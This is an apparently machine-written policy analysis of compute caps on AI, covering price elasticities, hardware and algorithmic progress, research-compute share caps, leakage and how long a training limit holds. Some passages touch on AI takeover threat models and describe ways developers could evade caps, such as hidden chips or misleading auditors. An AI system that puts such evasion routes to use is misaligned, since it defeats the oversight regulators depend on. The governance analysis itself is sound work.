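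Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared sales of the same freely downloadable models across hosting companies, which often charge different prices for them. Because the model is identical, a difference in sales between hosts probably owes more to price than to quality. The data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one model on one day. Comparing all hosts and models together gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is biased because better models both cost more and attract more users. Comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between hosts, and for whatever made a model popular on a particular day, gave 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.7 and 1.5.

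These figures describe the sales of a single host. A host that cuts its price by 1% gains some new business and also takes customers from other hosts. Hosts can't gain customers from each other this way if they all cut their prices by 1%, so the elasticity of the whole market must be smaller. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host, partly on price, for customers who don't choose one themselves, so some of the measured response may come from the software rather than from users.

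Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons paradox, which they define as a fall in cost that raises total spending, is unlikely in the short run. The paradox requires an elasticity above 1, but the number of operations can rise at a lower elasticity. In the worked example, with e at 0.5, the fall in chip costs alone raises operations by about 20% but cuts spending on them by 16%. Their conclusion therefore doesn't imply that cheaper chips would leave a cap slack.

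A sale in summer 2026 showed that many customers will switch models for a lower price. For most of the sale, OpenAI's new Terra and Luna models cost 60% and 90% less than before on OpenRouter. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Taken at face value, those increases imply price elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. But roughly three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models. Both were also less than three weeks old when the sale began and were probably still finding customers. In the six days after the sale ended, when the price had doubled, average daily use was 38% higher than during the sale.

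Two other studies of OpenRouter found lower elasticities. A student thesis by Lisk (2026), *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, covers 27 weeks of sales. The prices of individual models rarely changed, so Lisk combined the models into 20 groups by company and type, used each group's average price, and estimated an elasticity of 0.78. The estimate depends on the assumed size of the whole market, including sales that OpenRouter doesn't handle. Lisk assumed the market was twice OpenRouter's sales. Assuming one and a half times instead raises the estimate to 1.10.

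Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared the weekly sales, prices and test scores of AI models from February 2024 to May 2026. They found a price elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model, but they don't treat it as a clean measure of how buyers respond to price. Expensive models may have advantages missing from the data, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. An elasticity below 1 is also hard to reconcile with profit-seeking, since a company could raise its price, sell less and still earn more.

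Customers who rent whole computers in the cloud buy something closer to operations than to tokens. Hull and Sattath cite an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013. They also cite newer studies that found 0.63 to 0.94 across several groups of rented machines, and about 0.5 in a market where customers could choose between reliable machines and cheaper ones that the provider can take back.

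Researchers making forecasts have assumed price elasticities of demand both below and above 1. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that computing and electricity make up a small part of the value of AI services. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects the elasticity of demand for inference to be above 1, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

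Bornstein and Bedi, who proposed tradable allowances for inference, use a model whose elasticity is below 1 by construction. A company's error rate is 1/x^s, where x is the number of operations and s > 0 (k in their paper) describes how quickly extra computation reduces errors. At a cost of a per operation, the company does best by using (s/a)^(1/(s+1)) operations, so its elasticity is 1/(s+1). The model leaves out algorithmic progress. If each operation did A times as much, the company would use A^(−s/(s+1)) times as many operations, as the demand formula above gives for e = 1/(s+1). Under these assumptions, better algorithms would always reduce the demand for operations and could leave the allowances worthless.

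Excluding the figures from the sale, the measured elasticities range from about 0.5 to 1.2. The OpenRouter estimates probably exceed the short-run elasticity of the whole market, because they include customers who switch between sellers. That suggests a market-wide value somewhat below 1. But the tipping point of 0.88 is well inside the measured range, so the estimates don't show whether the cap in the example would bind.

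### From tokens to training runs

These studies measured how customers buy computing or answers from finished models. None measured how much computation developers want for training, and the elasticity of that demand is probably different for several reasons.

Tokens are a poor measure of effective compute, because a token from a weak model counts the same as one from a strong model. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of answers at the level of GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly steady during 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year, but the average price paid fell by only 17%. Customers spent much of the savings on better models. Larger models usually need more operations per token, so demand for operations could respond to price more strongly than demand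 for tokens does. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that models that reason at length before answering have no natural saturation point, because more computation keeps improving their answers.

Demirer and colleagues measured how sales responded to daily differences in price, but a company may need months to decide whether to build AI into a product. They suggest that steady price falls over several years could raise use far more than a brief price cut.

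Customers pay for answers, while developers pay for training to get a better model and recover the money by selling answers later. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) treats the cost of training as sunk once the model exists, so the cost of each further token depends on running the model. Customers' response to token prices is therefore a poor guide to training budgets, which depend more on how much extra revenue a better model brings in. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), the price that a company can charge for a token rises with the quality of the model and falls as the company sells more tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another has about 15 times its share of sales. With gains that large, a developer might spend heavily on training even if its customers were not very sensitive to price.

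Cheaper training also makes research cheaper. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, notes that smaller models and more efficient training might lead researchers to run more experiments and longer training runs. It cites Meta, where the electricity used for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged staff to find new uses. Estimates based on sales to customers would miss this rebound because it happens inside the company.

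### Limits of the model

The model assumes e is the same at every price and for every user. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) instead assumes that independent developers testing ideas are very sensitive to price, companies that have built AI into their products much less so, and operators of robots or medical systems hardly at all. On that view, the market's overall elasticity will fall as AI becomes essential to more businesses.

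Price falls can also push it the other way, because the most sensitive users expand the most. Suppose half of the initial operations come from users with an e of 0.5 and half from users with an e of 1.5, so the average is 1. After the changes in the example, a single group with an e of 1 would want 1.43 units, while these two groups together would want 1.82, about four fifths of it from the sensitive group. An estimate made at today's prices could therefore be too low for a cap meant to last ten years.

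A more serious problem is that k is unlikely to stay constant. When AI systems learn to do new kinds of work, people want more effective compute at the same price. In the example with an e of 0.5, the cap would bind after all if k rose by 74% over the same period.

Growth in k appears to have been much faster than that. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter's customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as many. Over the same period, the price of a given level of capability fell to about a twenty-seventh, if it kept falling at its average rate. With an elasticity of 0.7, that price fall would explain roughly a tenfold rise in use. Explaining the whole rise would take an elasticity of about 2.9, far above any of the estimates. OpenRouter was a young company gaining customers, but Zhang and colleagues found that its token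 volume grew no faster than the total Google reports across all its products. At Vercel, which runs a similar service, token volume doubled between May and July 2026 while spending rose 74%, so the average token became only about 13% cheaper. That price fall alone could double demand only if the elasticity were about 5.

Fast growth in k would keep a compute cap binding even if e were low, which is probably the best reason to doubt that a cap would stop binding soon. But a collapse in AI investment would lower k, much as the financial crisis lowered demand for carbon allowances in Europe.

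The demand model also assumes that users respond only to prices, but leading developers also respond to one another. Zhang and colleagues found that the revenue share of a leading model halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses. A developer in that position may train the largest model it can afford, whatever operations cost, and its purchases would then look inelastic. Under the formula, an e of 0.1 means that tripling A cuts demand for operations to 0.37 of its previous level, but a developer racing its rivals is unlikely to cut back like that.

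Suppose two laboratories each use one unit of compute for training, and both learn to train three times as efficiently. Each could now match its old model with a third of a unit. But if only one cut back, its rival's new model would have three times the effective compute of its own, so both keep using a full unit. In the formula, k has risen along with A and cancelled the saving. The amount such developers use depends mostly on how much money they can raise and how many chips they can get. A cap below that amount would bind however small their measured elasticity was.

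## What cheaper hardware does to a cap

In the demand model, cheaper chips tighten a cap on operations, which contradicts the second step of the argument from carbon markets. But lawmakers could instead limit the money a company spends on computing, the electricity its data centres draw, the number of chips it owns, or the share of its computing that goes to research. Better hardware affects each of these limits differently.

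### How fast the hardware improves

The 49% annual gain in price-performance is an average over an uneven period. Epoch AI found a gain of only about 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024. Price-performance then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The 90% confidence interval for the average runs from 36% to 66%.

Other measures of hardware have improved a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the number of operations a leading chip performs per unit of electricity doubles about every two years. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that the speed of a single chip has grown by 36% a year for operations on 16-bit numbers.

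The world's supply of AI chips has grown much faster than any of these. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the total had tripled within the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. There are signs of slowing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Higher spending alone would have produced growth of about 1.7-fold a year, and the rest came from chips that delivered more performance per dollar.

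Growth on this scale would quickly use up any headroom in a cap on operations. If a cap stood 20% above current use, and use tripled each year along with the stock of chips, the cap would bind after two months. Even a cap at ten times current use would bind in just over two years.

### What renters pay

Epoch AI's price-performance figures use the prices that companies pay to buy chips, but many AI developers rent chips by the hour from cloud companies. Rents have not fallen in step with improvements in the chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the hourly rental price of AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

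*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 cloud providers advertise. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price of chips released from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Only the oldest chips got cheaper, falling from $1.77 to $1.06. The price of chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45, although part of that increase probably comes from more powerful models joining the group. If the mix of listings stayed similar, an operation on a chip from the 2020 to 2023 group cost about 19% more at the end of the period than at the start.

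Advertised prices are an imperfect guide to what people pay. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The news site Transformer points out that such indexes can miss the private deals of the largest AI companies, the companies a compute cap would mostly target.

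Renting an H100 around the clock for a year costs about $24,000 at $2.74 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that buying one cost $26,000 in 2025, down from $30,000 in 2023. The rent also covers the server, electricity and building, but it still suggests that the chips are scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also describes a shortage of GPUs for rent.

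A shortage of chips works much like a binding cap, except that users pay a scarcity premium to chip owners instead of buying allowances. During the shortage, a cap on operations does not bind if it is set above what existing chips can perform, however much more computing people want. Cheaper hardware makes such a cap bind only once chip makers have supplied enough of it to users, and chip rents in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this can take years.

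### Operations, chips, electricity or money

Suppose a company carries out 10²⁷ FLOP a year and a regulator freezes one of four quantities at its present level. The table applies the growth rates above for five years and assumes the company always uses up-to-date chips.

| What the cap freezes | Annual improvement | FLOP allowed in year five | Annual cut needed to hold FLOP constant |
|---|---|---|---|
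| Operations | none | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | none |
| Number of chips | 36% | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 26% |
| Electricity | 40% | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 29% |
| Spending on hardware | 49% | 7.3 × 10²⁷ | 33% |

The spending figure could be from 4.7 to 12.6 × 10²⁷ within Epoch AI's confidence interval. The chip figure is probably too low for the very best chips. The 200-fold gain from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 nine years later is about 80% a year, or 19-fold over five years. That measure also includes gains from newer number formats. A company limited to a fixed number of chips would also have a reason to order bigger ones.

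A freeze on annual spending can allow even more growth if it starts during a boom. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so that year's purchases made up two thirds of it. If buyers kept spending the same amount each year, and each dollar bought 49% more computing power every year, the stock would grow to about 14 times its size in five years, ignoring chips that wear out.

All three looser caps can bind throughout the five years and still fail to hold computation down. They could also stop binding, and here the second step of the argument, that cheaper hardware lowers the need for the capped quantity, is partly right. If the elasticity e is 0.5, a 49% improvement in price-performance makes users want to spend 18% less on hardware, use 13% less electricity and buy 10% fewer chips. Hardware progress lowers desired spending when e is below 1, electricity demand when e is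 below about 0.84, and chip demand when e is below about 0.77. Measured elasticities lie on both sides of these values, so a cap on any of the three quantities could end up above demand.

Growth in demand currently masks this effect. The large cloud companies were increasing their investment by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, so a freeze on spending would bind almost at once. The effect is likely to show only if that investment slumps.

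Counting operations is not entirely safe either, because regulators may find it easier to count what chips could do at full speed than what they actually do. A chip often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If a cap counts peak speed, better memory gives users more results for each operation counted, which has the same effect in the demand model as a better algorithm. If it counts the operations actually performed, better memory only makes them cheaper.

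Traders planning a futures market in computing power face a similar problem. Transformer reports that they have no agreed unit to trade, and that the performance of rented Nvidia chips can vary by as much as 38%. A regulator would need to choose a unit before issuing tradable allowances.

### A fixed share of a growing total

A cap on the share of compute that goes to research does not set a fixed quantity. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their compute and then move most of it away from work that makes models more capable.

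Under the proposal, a company would log every job its chips run and convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It would then sort the jobs by purpose. Capabilities work includes anything that makes AI even slightly more capable, even if it also improves safety. Training new models, running experiments, generating training data and using AI models to help with any of these would all count. So would serving customers, if the company later trains on the results. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

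In Dean and Larsen's example, a company under no limit spends 66% of its compute on capabilities and 19% on serving customers. The rest goes to other research (such as safety) and misuse monitoring, or sits idle. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

In a blog post that reprints the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the time to build a more durable system. California legislators have since introduced SB 27, a bill with a percentage cap on research compute (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

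How much a share cap restricts research depends on how fast the company's total compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million by the end of 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year. The table shows a company growing at this rate from 100 units of compute.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
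|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Capabilities work at 66% | 66 | 264 | 1,056 |
| Capabilities work under a 15% cap | 15 | 60 | 240 |
| Capabilities work under a fixed cap of 15 units | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If total compute grows fourfold a year, the company under the 15% cap has almost as much compute for capabilities work after one year as it had before the cap, and 3.6 times as much after two. It still has 4.4 times less than it would have had without the cap, which amounts to a delay of about 13 months. The delay is longer when compute grows more slowly. It would be 16 months at threefold annual growth, and about 3.7 years if spending stopped growing and the only gains came from better price-performance.

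The 13 months is close to the delay Larsen and Dean estimate, but this may be a coincidence. The calculation assumes that progress depends only on the amount of compute, while their estimate is for a period when AI systems would be doing much of the research.

A more detailed model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. In the model, this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves the rate of progress. A share cap cuts research compute once but leaves its growth rate unchanged, so the model would predict a single delay, after which progress returns to its old pace. The model assumes that better software alone cannot cause runaway progress.

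The AI Futures Project expects a constant percentage cap to slow progress mainly early on, while models are still relatively weak, although a slowdown would be more useful later, when the risks are higher and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo say the cap would slow progress immediately. For the longer term, they would combine it with a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research.

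A share cap also leaves companies with a large reserve of computing power. In the table, a company that dropped the cap after two years could immediately increase its capabilities work from 240 units to 1,056. The AI Futures Project worries about this in international agreements, where idle or diverted compute could produce very fast progress if an agreement collapsed.

A company can raise its research allowance by increasing its total compute. Under a 15% cap, each extra unit of research compute requires about 6.7 extra units in total. This is not much of a burden for a company that can sell the other 5.7 units to customers at a profit, but a laboratory with few customers would have to leave them idle or use them for safety research. The cap would therefore favour companies that already have a large business.

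Where the diverted compute goes may matter as much as how much there is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In one case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed. Taking compute from customers and using it early for safety research lowers that chance to 51%. Among the rules Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. This result depends on how useful safety research turns out to be, which nobody knows, but it suggests that a cap on capabilities work would achieve less if the freed compute went mainly to customers.

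### Who can reach a given scale

Cheaper hardware also changes who needs watching. In an early account of this, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown described two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More people can afford to train a model of a given quality, which they called the access effect, and those already training models can train better ones with the same money, which they called the performance effect. They concluded that the biggest investors would tend to reach new capabilities first and could keep their lead even as older capabilities spread.

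Rough prices show the size of the access effect. At full speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours and costs around $760,000 at the October 2026 price. Real runs cost more because chips rarely reach full speed. If the cost fell in line with price-performance, the same run would cost about $100,000 five years later. A developer with a hundred times the money could still do a run a hundred times as large.

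A cap on operations removes the performance effect for the developers it binds, because they cannot use more operations however cheap these become. Developers it does not bind still benefit from both effects. Suppose one of them starts with a tenth of the capped amount, and operations per dollar rise 49% a year. It reaches the capped amount in a little under six years on a constant budget, or in about two if it doubles its budget every year.

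In 2025 the chips for a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, cost about $416,000 and drew about 11 kilowatts. After five years of improvement at the rates above, chips with the same computing power would cost about $57,000 and draw about 2 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Inspectors could hardly miss a site that size, but the 2-kilowatt cluster could run in an ordinary office.

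Carbon leakage happens when a carbon price in one place pushes emissions to another. A steelworks may move abroad or lose orders to foreign rivals that don't pay for their emissions. Leakage can also happen through fuel prices, because coal becomes cheaper for everyone else if Europe burns less of it. Colmer and colleagues found no sign that French manufacturers had moved their emissions abroad, so leakage is not always as large in practice as in theory.

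A compute cap could leak in the same ways. If the largest AI companies had to buy fewer chips, the rest would probably go to other buyers, and quickly if chips were as scarce as in 2026. There are plenty of other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A share cap would leak less through the chip market, because companies could keep buying chips to serve customers.

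Unlike carbon leakage, the access effect needs no cap to set it off, since hardware becomes cheaper for uncapped developers whether or not anyone else is capped. Their computing power also does little to undermine a cap aimed at dangerous capabilities until one of them reaches the scale the cap forbids, whereas every tonne of leaked carbon undermines a carbon cap immediately.

Leakage between countries is limited for now because most new AI computing power has gone to the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one and argues that this gives the United States room to slow down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take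 about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether, partly because much of its progress depends on American models and algorithms. A cap in the United States alone could therefore work for a limited time before leakage undermined it, and American companies could speed up again if China drew close.

Developers covered by a cap can also evade it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two general ways to do this. A company can mislead auditors about what its known chips are doing, or it can do forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about. Cheaper and more efficient hardware makes hidden chips easier to afford and harder to find.

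Dean and Larsen accept that their basic disclosure method could not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company allowed 15% for capabilities work could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap permits. If the company's total compute quadrupled in a year, the hidden amount would reach 24 units in the table above, more than the 15 units the cap allowed at the start.

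## What better algorithms do to a cap

Unlike cheaper hardware, which lets a company buy more operations, better algorithms let it do more with each one. A cap on operations, chips, electricity or spending does not adjust for this. The third step of the argument from carbon markets is that algorithmic progress reduces the need for operations until the cap stops binding. In the demand model, this happens only if the elasticity e is below 1 and the scale of demand, k, grows slowly. A cap seems more likely to keep binding while the AI systems trained under it continue to improve.

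### A tight cap and rising capability

When a cap of Q operations a year binds, users carry out exactly Q operations, so effective compute is A·Q, where A is algorithmic efficiency. Since Q is constant, effective compute grows at the same rate as A.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the yearly growth of effective compute in the largest training runs into factors of about 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms, which multiply to about 11. A binding cap on operations removes the first two factors and leaves the third. After five years at these rates, effective compute would be about 240 times its starting level under the cap and about 180,000 times without it. The cap would prevent most of the growth, but capability would still rise well above its starting level.

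The regulator may get no warning of this from the allowance price. In the demand model with e equal to 1, the total price of an operation under a binding cap is k/Q, which does not depend on A. Suppose the cap is one unit, k starts at 1.2 and grows by 50% a year, and the cost of an operation falls by 30% a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total price of an operation | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.70 | 4.05 |
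| Allowance price | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.21 | 3.71 |
| Effective compute if algorithms triple each year | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Effective compute if algorithms stand still | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Allowance prices rise steadily, and they are the same whether capability is growing rapidly or has stopped growing. With e above 1, faster algorithmic progress would raise the allowance price, so the scheme would look strictest when its limit on capability was weakening fastest.

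Estimates used in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises by about 7 points each time effective compute triples, rather than in proportion to compute. In September 2026, four points separated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. So if a cap froze training compute and algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, the best score could still rise each year by more than the gap between those two models. This assumes that better algorithms substitute perfectly for more operations, which is doubtful.

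### What counts as abatement

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from an old boiler or a new one. If a steelworks learns to make twice as much steel per tonne emitted, it can cut its emissions or make more steel, but total emissions from the plants in the scheme still stay within the cap. A compute cap can fail because better algorithms get more capability from each unit of compute. For a carbon cap to fail in the same way, each tonne emitted this year would have to warm the planet three times as much as a tonne emitted last year.

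Cleaner equipment is one of the best ways for a firm to abate under a carbon cap, and more efficient algorithms serve the same purpose under a compute cap meant to save energy. A company that answers the same questions with a third of the operations has abated. As long as the cap binds, another company will buy and use its spare allowances, so total operations stay at the cap and the efficiency gain produces more or better answers for the same electricity.

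If the aim is to limit capability, the same gain in efficiency lets laboratories get around the cap. A laboratory that learns to train a given model with a third of the operations can use the operations it saves to train a stronger one. Abatement would then have to mean a reduction in effective compute. By that measure, the cap in the toy case with three firms achieved 240 units of abatement in year two, although effective compute still tripled.

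An allowance price also rewards efficiency. In year three of the table above, an algorithm that saves one operation saves its user 4.05, compared with 0.34 without a cap. A carbon price is meant to create this incentive, but under a cap on capability, it encourages companies to do the research that weakens the cap.

### How fast algorithms improve

The range of yearly gains that Barnett cites in *The Closing Window*, from 3-fold to 60-fold, joins two quite different measurements.

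The low end comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports their finding that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The high end comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works.

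Several other estimates lie between these or below them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues that separates small training runs from large ones. The newest estimate published by Epoch AI is in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter article that gives Anson Ho's own view, not the institute's.

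| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Runs of the largest size | 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| First phase of training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | Ho and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro scores, 2023–2024 | about 3.4× | Mertens and colleagues |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | 3.5× | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* |
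| All of training, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | Epoch AI |
| Matching an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | MIRI |

Part of the disagreement is about which kind of training to count. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge amount of text, and in post-training the developer refines it, for example by teaching it to reason through a problem before answering. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining. Post-training has become much more important since 2023, but developers publish so little about its compute use that no estimate covers it properly. Epoch AI's article cites a rough tenfold gain in efficiency on some benchmarks from the first reasoning models alone.

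Scher's figures are high mainly because they measure catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less computation after someone has reached it. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the computation. Mertens and colleagues found a similar difference between leading and catching up. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the computation used by the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period they studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across the field contributed only about 7.5-fold. But the computation that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included.

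The data are also thin. For each of several scores on a general index of AI ability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least computation so far. The yearly gains ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, depending on the score, with a weighted average of 57-fold and a median of 16-fold. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two models known for using a lot of computation were driving the result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated catch-up. Scher expects about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

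Ho gives an example of how such lines go wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which as a trend would be a gain of about 240 million-fold a year. More elaborate statistical models avoid such results but rely on assumptions that may be wrong. For example, Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer's algorithms were equally good at any given time, and a critic has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Estimates also depend on the performance threshold chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy threshold makes algorithms look unimportant, because early models could reach it by using more computation, while a hard one makes algorithms look responsible for almost all progress.

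The most important question for a compute cap is whether algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of language model, and the Transformers that replaced them at several sizes. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP makes it more than 20,000 times as efficient, though this extrapolates across at least five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, some of the measured progress came from running the same algorithm at a larger scale. A cap that stopped training runs from growing would also stop that part of the progress.

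Ho doubts that scale explains all capability gains, since capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better training data probably explains much of the rest, and a cap on operations does little to stop a developer from buying or writing better data.

Falling prices are a poor substitute for these measurements because they also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the same research puts the algorithmic part at about threefold a year, close to the fourfold Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025.

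### How long a limit holds

Suppose a dangerous capability now takes K operations to train, and a training limit forbids runs above L operations, where L is smaller than K. If algorithms become g times as efficient every year, then after t years the capability takes K/gᵗ operations. The limit stops holding it back when that number has fallen to L:

K/gᵗ = L, so t = ln(K/L) / ln(g)

With K at 10²⁷ and L at 10²⁵, K/L is 100. The limit holds for about 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.0 years at g = 10 and 1.1 years at g = 60. The table gives durations for other ratios and rates.

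| Yearly gain, g | K is 10 × L | K is 100 × L | K is 1,000 × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Making the limit ten times stricter extends its effect by the same amount of time whatever its starting level, about two years at g = 3 but only seven months at g = 60. A regulator who wants a lasting effect therefore has to keep lowering L or slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

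The right value of g depends on whether anyone has already trained a model with the capability in question. If a 10²⁷ FLOP model exists when the limit takes effect, developers can copy its methods or train smaller models on its answers, and the higher catch-up rates apply. If nobody has gone beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, there is no stronger model to learn from, and Ho notes that distillation cannot give a developer capabilities beyond those of the largest model already trained. The lower, frontier rates are then the better guide, and the limit might last four years or more. A limit adopted before developers pass it would therefore hold for longer than the same limit adopted afterwards.

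Nobody knows how much compute a capability needs until somebody trains a model that has it. If a government believes a capability needs 10²⁷ operations and the true number is 10²⁶, the cap lasts half as long as planned.

The formula also gives the time until a forbidden run would fit on unmonitored hardware. The largest cluster that the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, performs about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at full speed, roughly a two-thousandth of 10²⁷. A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need no more than that after about 6.9 years at g = 3, 3.3 years at g = 10 and 1.9 years at g = 60. Real developers would need longer, because chips rarely reach full speed and 16 of them have limited memory. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

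Getting around a compute cap takes less algorithmic progress if the model already exists. According to *The Closing Window*, a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Once a company has trained a dangerous model and the model's files have leaked, a limit on training does not stop people from using it.

### Whether a cap slows the research

The formula treats g as a constant, but researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might lower g. Since ln(g) is the denominator, halving ln(g) would double how long the cap lasts.

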